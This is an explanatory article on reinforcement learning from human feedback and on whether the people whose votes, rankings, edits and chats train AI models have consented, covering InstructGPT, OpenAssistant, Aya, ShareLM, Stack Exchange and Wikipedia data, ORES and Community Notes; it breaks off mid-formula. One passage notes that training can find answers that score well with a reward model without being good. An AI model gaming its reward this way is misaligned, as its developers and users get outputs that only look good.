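# Crowdsourced human feedback for training AI models, and whether contributors consent to it

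## How human feedback trains a language model, and who gives it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's recorded judgements to predict which answers they would prefer, and trains an AI model to produce such answers. Developers use it to turn a language model, a program that continues text, into a chatbot that answers questions in a way people like. The judgements may be rankings, votes or clicks on a thumbs-up button, and developers infer others from behaviour, such as whether a user kept chatting. Some people are paid for their judgements. Many others volunteer for open projects, vote on public leaderboards, edit community websites or simply use a chatbot, and not all of them know that a company may train a model on what they did. Whether they have consented to this, and whether anyone owes them something for it, depends partly on how developers use their judgements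 in training.

### From a pretrained model to a chatbot

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The resulting "base" model can reproduce many facts but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar notes about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had further training after pretraining (post-training), answered in two sentences and stopped.

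The classic method of post-training comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers. The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate such answers to about 13,000 prompts (what users type in). Imitation teaches a model the question-and-answer format, but it gives the model only one answer to copy for each prompt and no information about which answers to avoid.

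The contractors also compared answers. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which is a large part of why the method works. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair shows which of two answers a person judged better. These comparisons, called preference data, are noisy. The contractors had to guess what the customer who wrote the prompt had wanted, and two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

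### How a vote becomes a score

During the last stage of training, the model produces far more answers than people could read, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model. It scores any answer with a single number. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of a word.

The link between votes and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

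P(A beats B) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

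The developers train the reward model by correcting these predictions against real votes. For each vote they compute a loss, −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one), which is small when the chosen answer already had a much higher score and large when it had a lower one. They then change the reward model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A new vote for A raises A's score and lowers B's, and a vote for B does the reverse. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite result, which here is 0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B. If each score moved by a tenth of that probability, one vote for A would raise A's predicted chance of being chosen from 73% to about 74%, while one vote for B would cut it to about 70%.

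The two pushes cancel out when 73 of every 100 voters choose A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this training process as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data.

The arithmetic above treats the two scores as separate numbers. In a real reward model, the same parameters produce every score, so a vote on one pair of answers also shifts the scores of answers that nobody has compared. A limited number of votes can therefore help score an unlimited number of answers. Because the parameters are shared, the finished model also contains no separate entry for a person's vote that someone could later find and delete.

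Ouyang and colleagues tested how far the votes generalise by training reward models on the votes of four-fifths of their contractors and checking the predictions against those of the remaining fifth. The models predicted the unseen contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. The drop is small, but all the contractors had come through the same hiring process and had the same instructions. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and their own staff, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

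Reinforcement learning can begin once the reward model is trained. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The InstructGPT team ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts from customers and used no new human judgements.

Left to run freely, the process goes wrong. A reward model only approximates what people like, and a strong enough search will find answers that score well without being good. Developers guard against this by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

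score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start).

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β set at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined this penalty with a reward model, which the researchers had trained by asking people to pick the best of four pieces of text.

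Human feedback improved the model so much that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Direct preference optimisation, one of the newer methods with fewer steps, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, but it still starts from the same kind of human choice.

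### What human judgements still do

Since 2022, developers have automated much of this work. When an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the reward. For other tasks, another AI model can judge the answers, often using a list of written principles or a marking scheme. Cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

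AI-written example answers have largely replaced human ones, but it is less clear whether AI can replace human preference data. Academic studies find that AI judges' preferences train models about as well as people's, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as an advantage over competitors. Lambert's rule of thumb may explain this difference: human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but contain systematic errors, such as a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Training then builds those errors into the new model. Some research finds that sending hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge gives the best balance. People also still write the tests and decide the correct answers that developers use to measure everything else.

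*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account from inside Meta, describes how the company trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. Predictions of how ordinary users would react played a supporting part, because the user data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Social chat is about the most favourable case for human judgement, since no automatic check can establish that a conversation was engaging, so the result is little guide to how much human feedback goes into training a model in mathematics.

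There is less public evidence about general-purpose chatbots. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not specify how much of it came from people. Human judgements still play a part in training, but neither company gives a quantity, so outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

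### Pretraining text and feedback

Much of the public argument about AI training concerns the text that companies copy for pretraining, which serves a different purpose from feedback. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Feedback marks one output as better than another, or as good or bad, and training uses it to make the preferred kind of output more likely. Feedback is also collected on a much smaller scale. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, while the comparisons behind InstructGPT covered some 33,000 prompts.

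Wikipedia's contribution to AI is mostly text. Its articles are useful for training because they are long, factual and free to read, and developers can train on them without anyone having to judge them. But developers have also used some editors' decisions to undo bad edits as feedback, treating them as comparisons between a worse version of a passage and a better one. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow also provides both text, in its answers, and judgements, in the votes on them. Members of either site can therefore contribute in both ways just by taking part in the site. Repurposing means using a contribution for a purpose other than the one the person gave it for, and it is the normal case with votes and edits.

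### Who gives the feedback

Contributors, meaning all the people whose judgements, text or behaviour developers use as feedback, fall into roughly five groups.

| Contributor | What they give | What they get | What they are likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Example answers, rankings, safety ratings | Wages, often low | That they are labelling data, but often not for whom |
| Volunteers | Answers and rankings for an open project | No pay; usually a dataset or model that anyone can use | The purpose, because the project announces it |
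| Members of community sites | Votes and edits meant for the site | The site itself, and a reputation on it | Often nothing about the reuse |
| Voters on public leaderboards | A choice between two chatbots' answers | Free use of the chatbots, and a public ranking | That votes rank the models; less often that they may help train them |
| Ordinary users | Thumbs, choices between answers, continued chats | The chatbot's service | Whatever they took in from notices and settings |

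Most documented human feedback has come from paid annotators. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that nearly all of those using human feedback to steer large language models relied on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, which draws on reporting from 2023 and 2024, describes Kenyan workers who earned as little as $2 an hour, compared with $10 to $25 for annotators in the United States. Some of these workers did not know which company would use their labels or what the labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Practices may have changed since. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, commits the company to working only with platforms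 that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' welfare.

Volunteers, by contrast, are unpaid but know what their work is for. In OpenAssistant, the best-known volunteer project, they wrote and ranked chatbot answers for a dataset that anyone could download. Voters on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also choose to take part when they compare two anonymous answers, though voting there looks more like answering an opinion poll than training a model. But when researchers train on data from community sites such as Reddit or Stack Overflow, Kirk and colleagues note, the sites' users "unknowingly become the 'raters'".

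Ordinary users give explicit feedback when they deliberately rate an answer, for example with a thumbs-up, and implicit feedback when they continue a conversation. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes of an answer. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training information, and Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* likewise lists data from "users or crowd workers". Not all user ratings are used for training, since some companies collect them only to compare models.

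Users can also supply the prompts and conversations that other people judge. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from customers who had seen a recurring notice in its trial interface that their data could be used for training, and hired contractors ranked the answers. Meta took conversations from its live services, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had annotators judge the replies. A single comparison in a training set may therefore depend on both a paid annotator who knew the task was to rate a chatbot and a user who thought of the exchange as a chat.

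## Volunteer projects that collect feedback in the open

OpenAssistant started in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, as an attempt to build a free alternative with volunteers instead of contractors. LAION, a registered association in Hamburg that publishes open datasets for AI, ran the website. Commercial laboratories kept most of their preference data private, so outside researchers had little human feedback to train on, and the organisers wanted to fill that gap. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) documents the procedure in enough detail to follow one contribution from start to finish.

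The volunteers wrote both halves of nearly all the conversations. One person typed a question as if to a chatbot, another typed the chatbot's answer, and others judged what both had written.

### From a prompt to a finished conversation

In one prompt in the published data, a volunteer asked why we can't divide by 0. Writing prompts was a popular task, and volunteers submitted far more than others could answer, so the software chose prompts by lottery and continued only a limited number at a time.

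Each prompt also needed three reviews from other volunteers. Reviewers marked spam, personal information, hate speech, sexual content and text in the wrong language, and they could rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The acceptance threshold in the project's settings was 0.6, so a prompt needed at least two approvals out of three if each review counted as a yes or a no.

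An accepted prompt became the root of a "conversation tree". Volunteers playing the assistant wrote competing replies to it, often after looking things up, and each reply went through three reviews. Other volunteers then played the user again and asked a follow-up question or changed the subject. The settings allowed two assistant replies to each user message, one user message after each assistant reply, and about nine messages in all, which is enough for one prompt, two replies, two follow-ups and four further replies. Any path down from the root can be read as a separate conversation, so a single prompt yields several training examples. If moderators deleted a message, everything below it was deleted too, regardless of quality.

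When a message had more than one assistant reply, three volunteers ranked the replies from best to worst. Under the project's guidelines, they were to prioritize accuracy and helpfulness and ignore a reply's length and their own beliefs. They were also to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct one but above a wrong one. The rankings therefore reflect how well volunteers thought each reply followed these rules, and only partly which reply they liked.

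### Merging three rankings into one

Volunteers often disagreed, so the project combined their rankings into one order for each set of replies. It used ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many people ranked each one above the other. It then accepts these results one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

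Suppose three volunteers rank replies A, B and C as follows.

| Pair | Volunteer 1: A, B, C | Volunteer 2: B, A, C | Volunteer 3: A, C, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | A | A | A | A wins 3–0 |
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |

The method first ranks A above C, because all three volunteers agreed on that, and then adds A above B and B above C. These three preferences don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, although only one of the three volunteers gave that order.

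Majorities can also run in a circle. If the ballots had been A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three volunteers would have put A above B, two B above C, and two C above A. Ranked pairs breaks the circle by leaving out the weakest result in it. With only three ballots on three replies, all the majorities in a circle are the same size, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. The settings described above allow at most two replies to a message, so no circle can form and merging is a plain majority vote. But the team changed its settings during the project, and ranked pairs works for any number of replies.

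The team then used pairs from the merged ranking to train a reward model of the same kind as InstructGPT's. Merging removes information about disagreement among the volunteers, because a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote produce the same order. If the team had trained the model on each ballot separately, a 2–1 split would have pushed the predicted probability of the majority's choice towards 67% instead of towards certainty.

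### What the volunteers produced

Over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks for the version of the dataset that Köpf and colleagues described. It contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Language models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and people wrote the rest. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete. Another 52,159, almost four-fifths of the total, were single prompts still waiting in the lottery, with no replies.

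The team used the data to train several openly available models and reported consistent improvements over the versions not trained on it, which slightly overstates the results. On an average of standard language tests, the Falcon model with 40 billion parameters rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training only on the conversations that volunteers had ranked highest, but the smaller Pythia model stayed at 60.3.

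The team also compared two versions of Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA to see what the rankings added. It trained the first to imitate volunteers' replies, then made the second by training the first further with reinforcement learning against the reward model.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from contests that a language model judged | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
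| OpenAI Evals, a collection of mixed tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Average of standard language tests | 68.0 | 68.5 | not given |

After reinforcement learning, the model's answers did better with the judge, but its programming got worse. The same step had brought large and uniform gains for InstructGPT. Köpf and colleagues suspected that the difference was partly due to what people had ranked. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers written by the model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers. Human writing contains few of the mistakes typical of language models, so a reward model trained on it gets little training in detecting them.

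Open Assistant originally planned to follow InstructGPT and have volunteers rank a model's answers. The team used rankings of human replies instead because it was already collecting them to filter spam and control quality. It intended to test its explanation later by collecting rankings of model-written answers, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

An early draft of the paper reported a more favourable result, with people preferring the answers of a Pythia-based OpenAssistant model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 48.3% of the time. The German technology magazine Heise cited this finding in *OpenAssistant*, its report on the release, and attributed the near-tie partly to OpenAssistant's looser censorship. The published version's test scores support some scepticism, since a Pythia-based model scored 0.10 on OpenAI Evals against 0.87 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

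### Who did the work, and how the project checked it

A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the dataset, so their interests and values probably count for more in it than other people's. The best evidence on who the volunteers were comes from a survey that the team announced on Discord, the chat service where the project's community met. Of those who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. But only 270 people answered, about 2% of all volunteers, and the most committed ones were the likeliest to see the announcement. (Nearly all of them were glad to have taken part, which carries the same caveat.)

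In the finished conversations of the final release, English accounts for 48% of messages and Spanish for 21%. Köpf and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and they thank one of them, Carlos Santana. Publicity such as a popular video can change what a dataset contains when the project accepts any volunteer. Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, has only 14 messages in the entire release.

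Some volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT, which defeated the purpose of collecting human writing. The guidelines forbade it, moderators banned people they caught and deleted their contributions, and the team searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". The team accepted that it would have missed some of this text.

Points largely took the place of wages as an incentive. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more than writing a prompt, but a large part of the reward came later, and only if other volunteers ranked the reply highly. Volunteers lost points for messages that others marked as spam or voted down. The website published daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and the original plan also included merchandise for the top contributors. Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative votes against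 them so that a few moderators could find the worst offenders among thousands of people.

The checks did remove some of the worst material. An automatic detector gave deleted messages an average toxicity score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for those that stayed. Even the higher figure is low, so moderators must have removed many messages for other reasons, such as factual errors or bad grammar. A leaderboard that rewarded people for doing more, and a progress bar meant to encourage longer replies, may also have worsened the imbalance among contributors.

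### What the project told its volunteers

Köpf and colleagues state that users "were fully informed about contributing to a public dataset". Users could also learn this from the project's name and publicity. In the official April announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) called the data "an invaluable tool for any developer" building such models.

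The project was less clear about commercial use. An undated copy of LAION's *Terms of Service* survives on a website that Bancolombia, a Colombian bank, runs on the project's software. If volunteers in 2023 saw the same wording, they agreed that their texts would serve "scientific purposes", in particular the improvement of the AI, and would not be protected by copyright. In *open assistant release*, team member Stanley (2023) told readers that the data carried a Creative Commons licence and that companies could use it commercially. LAION's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the page for the final version, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. Köpf and colleagues, however, recommended the trained models for academic research only.

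Volunteers who followed OpenAssistant's publicity would have expected companies to use the data, but those who had read only the terms could reasonably have expected scientists to use it. Despite this gap, OpenAssistant came closer to informed consent than any other large source of feedback from its period.

Publication also exposed writers more than judges. Every message in the final release carries a code for the person who wrote it, so anyone can gather all the messages from one account. Reviews and rankings appear only as averages, counts and merged positions, so nobody can tell from the public file who submitted a particular one. Open Assistant's *Privacy Policy*, which is still on the same Bancolombia site, let volunteers withdraw their consent and ask for their personal data to be erased. LAION could erase the data from its own copy, but other people soon make many copies of a public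 dataset.

### Why OpenAssistant ended

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023, nine months after it began. Willison summarised the reasons in *OpenAssistant is Completed*: the organisers considered it a success that other teams had already used the dataset for training, and they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation. The final release contains data up to 5 November, with 208,584 messages and 13,854 finished trees.

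Some supporters of Open Assistant felt let down. In a complaint on the project's GitHub page, *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the organisers of promising a revolution and then going quiet, and wrote of feeling "disappointed and betrayed". Another participant replied that everyone involved was basically a volunteer with a job and a life. A member of the team then explained that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. The team member offered to hand the project to anyone who would run it.

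The licence lessened the disappointment for people who had given their time to the dataset, because they could still download it. It helped those who had hoped for a lasting free rival to ChatGPT much less. They could download the models too, but few people owned a computer powerful enough to run the larger ones. The volunteers had supplied the text and the judgements without pay, but the project still needed servers, moderators and managers every month.

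### Writing in many languages: Aya

Aya, a project of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, asked volunteers to write instructions and answers in their own languages instead of voting. These examples were meant to teach a model, by imitation, to follow requests in languages with little training material.

Volunteers also wrote templates. A template is text with gaps, such as a natural way of asking a question in Yoruba. Software fills the gaps with entries from an existing dataset, so one template can produce thousands of training examples. *Aya Model* (2024) reports templates in 74 languages, 33 of them with few digital resources, covering 44 datasets. Together with the volunteers' own examples and a body of translated text, the templates brought the Aya collection to 513 million examples. After filtering, the developers used 18.9 million of the template examples,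 in 51 languages, to train the model.

Aya also gave some of its contributors academic credit. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 authors, 14 of whom give the Cohere For AI Community as their affiliation, where an academic would normally name a university. Authorship of a research paper can help a career. OpenAssistant's volunteers could choose to be named on a web page of acknowledgements. They could also earn a position on a leaderboard, but that has little value once the website closes.

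### Donating one's own chats: ShareLM

ShareLM collects conversations that people are having anyway, whereas OpenAssistant and Aya asked people to produce data. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend built ShareLM, a free Chrome extension described in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), so that users could give the public the kind of data that chatbot companies already collect for themselves.

After installing the extension, the user accepts the terms and receives a random ID without registering. On a supported chat page, the extension copies both sides of the conversation to the user's own computer, and a banner across the top shows that it is recording. For the next 24 hours, the user can read the conversation, rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or delete it. The extension then sends any conversation the user hasn't deleted to the researchers' server, where a program removes names,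 addresses and phone numbers. The researchers also check the data by hand before each public release.

The terms are unusually frank. They state that the conversations will be public, that the content could identify the user despite the precautions, and that the researchers can remove a conversation from the dataset but not from copies people have already downloaded. They also warn that uninstalling the extension does not delete earlier contributions.

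Installing the extension is opt-in, but it then shares every conversation on a supported page unless the user pauses the recording or deletes the chat in time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose this design to avoid tiring people with a button for every chat. The delay before sharing gives a careful user real control, but it does little for someone who stops noticing the banner. In a trial with ten people, only half reported using the window where they could rate or delete their chats.

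Those ten people found the extension easy to use, with average scores of 4.7 or 4.8 out of 5. Recruiting more users was harder, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the number of users was "still not large". The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations, but that figure includes several large datasets that other researchers had gathered, such as WildChat, which supplied more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Two earlier donation tools had already closed. ShareGPT collected over 400,000 conversations, 90,000 of which became a public dataset, before its interface shut down, and Collective Cognition also went inactive.

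### Volunteer feedback since 2025

No similar volunteer project has clearly replaced OpenAssistant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presented Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, and named OpenAssistant as the only other open multilingual dataset of human preferences its creators knew of. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov instead of relying on volunteers, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This let Meta choose the languages, which include Hindi. At least ten people judged the answers to 2,582 of the prompts, enough to study how people disagree instead of merging their views into one ranking.

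Volunteers still work on smaller projects, often for the sake of their own language. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes people with no background in machine learning who annotate data and check its quality in their native languages. One interviewee said that researchers in Thailand were keen to build datasets together because so few good ones existed in Thai.

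Newer designs for donating chats ask for permission in smaller steps. In the *Public AI Data Flywheel*, chats stay private by default and contribute only to overall statistics. Users can separately agree to let approved researchers analyse their chats, or select individual chats to publish. For each published chat, they choose the licence, which AI uses to accept, and whether to appear under a username, under a pseudonym or anonymously. ShareLM, by contrast, publishes chats unless the user steps in. The Flywheel's approach will probably collect less data, because publishing each chat takes effort.

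Letting contributors control their own chats does not give them a say in how the project is run. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a proposal for communities to evaluate chatbots themselves, criticises large collections of conversations for treating those conversations as generic data. It finds that communities have almost no part in governing the collections or defining what a good answer is. OpenAssistant's volunteers could judge any reply, but they used the organisers' guidelines to do so.

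The French government is trying to solve the problem of upkeep by having public institutions run a project. Its Ministry of Culture and its digital directorate, DINUM, run compar:IA, a free website where people compare chatbots' answers in French. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a service that makes no money from its users and publishes their prompts and preferences under open licences, which let both companies and researchers use them. The Digital Public Goods Alliance recognised it as a digital public good in November 2025. By January 2026 the team was extending it to other European languages through agreements with individual partners and hoped eventually to share its governance.

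## How votes and corrections on community sites become training data

Members of community sites judge each other's writing, and developers can collect far more of these judgements than any volunteer AI project has gathered. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba used votes on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, to create about 15 million pairs of better and worse answers. Members had cast those votes to help later readers find good answers. Developers need a rule for turning such votes into preference data, and the rule has to account for the many reasons besides quality that people vote.

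### Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange

Reddit is a discussion site of themed forums called subreddits, where readers vote comments up or down. In 2022 Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta turned some of these votes into the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Each pair contains two people's replies to the same question or request, with a label showing which reply readers collectively preferred.

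*VPO* (2024) describes a comment's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Always preferring the higher score would favour early comments, which have had longer to collect votes. Suppose a comment posted at 9 a.m. has 60 points and one posted at 11 a.m. has 40. The first may be better, or it may just have had two more hours to collect votes, so the dataset leaves the pair out. If the scores were reversed, the later comment would become the preferred answer, because it scored higher in less time. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that ELI5, an earlier Reddit dataset, did not use posting times this way.

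The rule does not remove every distortion. A comment posted just before a thread becomes popular can overtake an older, better one, and readers may upvote a comment because it is funny or because they agree with it. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the lengths of the two comments partly predict which one won, although the rest of the text also helps predict this. A few posts with hundreds of comments could also dominate the data, so developers usually take at most five pairs from each post.

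Researchers at Anthropic had used a different rule for Stack Exchange a year earlier. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score of

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number,

and added a point if the person who had asked the question had accepted the answer. They then picked two answers to the same question with different scores. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 7 upvotes scores 3, so the second is the better one. If the asker had accepted the first, both would score 3 and could not form a pair. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so the rule ignores a gap that could easily come from one answer having had more readers. This produced 5.8 million training pairs. For Reddit, the researchers chose a few dozen subreddits that they considered high in quality and labelled whichever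 comment had more upvotes as better, which gave them another 1.1 million pairs with no correction for timing.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Alibaba project, compares the sites. The researchers trained three copies of the same model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site (Stack Exchange, Reddit or the question site Quora). They tested how often each copy picked the right answer from a pair. In one test, the "right" answer was the one a real user of Chatbot Arena had preferred. Another test, RewardBench, covers chat, reasoning and safety. Guessing would score about 50 on either.

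| Source of votes | Arena users' choices | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 83.3 |

Reddit's votes were barely better than chance at predicting which chatbot answer people would like. Votes on mathematics answers did as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, even though most of the test questions had nothing to do with mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained larger models on all 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate mistakes, but no better at predicting subjective preferences. They suspect that some of the subjective tests reward stylistic features such as length. Stack Exchange votes therefore seem to be a better guide to whether an answer is correct than to whether people will like it.

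Alibaba has also used these votes outside research. Its team added the resulting model to the company's internal RLHF pipeline and reported gains of 4% to 8% on its own evaluations.

Askell and colleagues could download the votes from public archives without asking the voters. Stack Exchange itself published one of these archives. Such archives show how many votes an answer received but not who cast them, so a developer could not ask individual voters for permission. A vote has no text to license, but Stack Exchange's open licence covers the text of answers, whose writers are also easier to identify.

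Developers can apply the same idea to almost any public sign of approval. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) builds its pairs from citations, on the principle that a community's everyday behaviour reveals what it values. A scientist who cites a paper to support an argument therefore contributes implicit feedback.

### Reverted edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors constantly undo each other's changes, and the site publishes the full history of every page. Askell and colleagues turned part of this history into 1.4 million training pairs. They searched for the notes editors leave when they undo suspected vandalism, such as a joke put in place of a scientist's date of birth. They then extracted the page before and after each repair, kept only the sections that had changed, and labelled the repaired version as better.

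The label is fairly reliable because few people prefer a vandalised page, but for the same reason it does little to distinguish a good passage from an excellent one. It also depends on one editor's suspicion, which may have been wrong. The researchers removed citations and links to tidy the text, so a model trained on these pairs could not learn much about sourcing, which Wikipedia's editors care about a great deal.

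Askell and colleagues first trained a reward model on millions of pairs drawn from votes and reverts on the three sites, then on a much smaller set of judgements about the task they wanted it to perform. The first stage helped most when the second set was small. It also worked better when the researchers discarded some of what the communities had expressed. They attached the labels "good" and "bad" to each answer separately and taught the model which label fitted, rather than which of two answers ranked higher. With 500 pairs in the second stage, this worked about 5 percentage points better than training on the original rankings. Their explanation was that a detailed ranking learned from one site often has to be unlearned for another task, while a rough distinction between good and bad carries over more easily.

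The models in these experiments are long out of date, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. *WorldPM* later used the same method with more votes and larger models.

Editors revert vandalism to repair an encyclopaedia, but Askell and colleagues used these reverts to teach a model what people prefer. The procedure they describe involved downloading the edit history without contacting the editors. Unlike votes, reverts appear in that history under the name of the account that made them, so asking the editors for their consent would have been possible, though laborious.

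### Labels that Wikipedia's editors gave on purpose

Wikipedia's editors also supplied judgements on request to train the site's own machine-learning tools. ORES, a service supported by the Wikimedia Foundation's engineers, estimated in real time whether an edit was damaging or made in good faith. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) reports that ORES went online in July 2015 and covered 42 language editions. Editors labelled a sample of past edits, and the developers used those labels to train a classifier that scored new edits. Volunteers built tools that used the scores, for example to flag suspicious edits for people who check for vandalism or to find newcomers who needed help.

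The classifiers' scores depended on who made an edit as well as on the quality of the writing. On English Wikipedia they used 24 features of each edit, including whether the account was new and whether it belonged to an administrator, according to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019). ORES therefore tended to give lower scores to edits by newcomers and unregistered users. The researchers were studying people who edit through the anonymity network Tor, and they had to neutralise these features to judge the edits themselves. Volunteers who labelled edits for ORES had agreed to help train a classifier, but newcomers whose edits it scored may not have heard of it.

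ORES was unusually open about such problems. The paper *ORES* (Halfaker, 2019) presents the service as a way for more people to take part in arguments about Wikipedia's algorithms, and describes several cases in which they did. The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing.

*Wikibench* (2024) describes a system that lets editors discuss difficult cases and shape how the community puts the dataset together, instead of only filling in labels that someone else has designed. A field study on Wikipedia found that the resulting data recorded where editors agreed, disagreed or were unsure, which is information that OpenAssistant's merged rankings lost. Wikibench's datasets are for testing AI models, though, and training needs far more examples than people could discuss one by one.

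### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has to combine ratings on a much larger scale, from people who often dislike each other's politics. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In an early version, called Birdwatch, at least 84% of a note's raters had to call it helpful. A coordinated group could exploit this rule, as could any political camp that happened to supply most of the raters.

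Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the simple vote with a formula that predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

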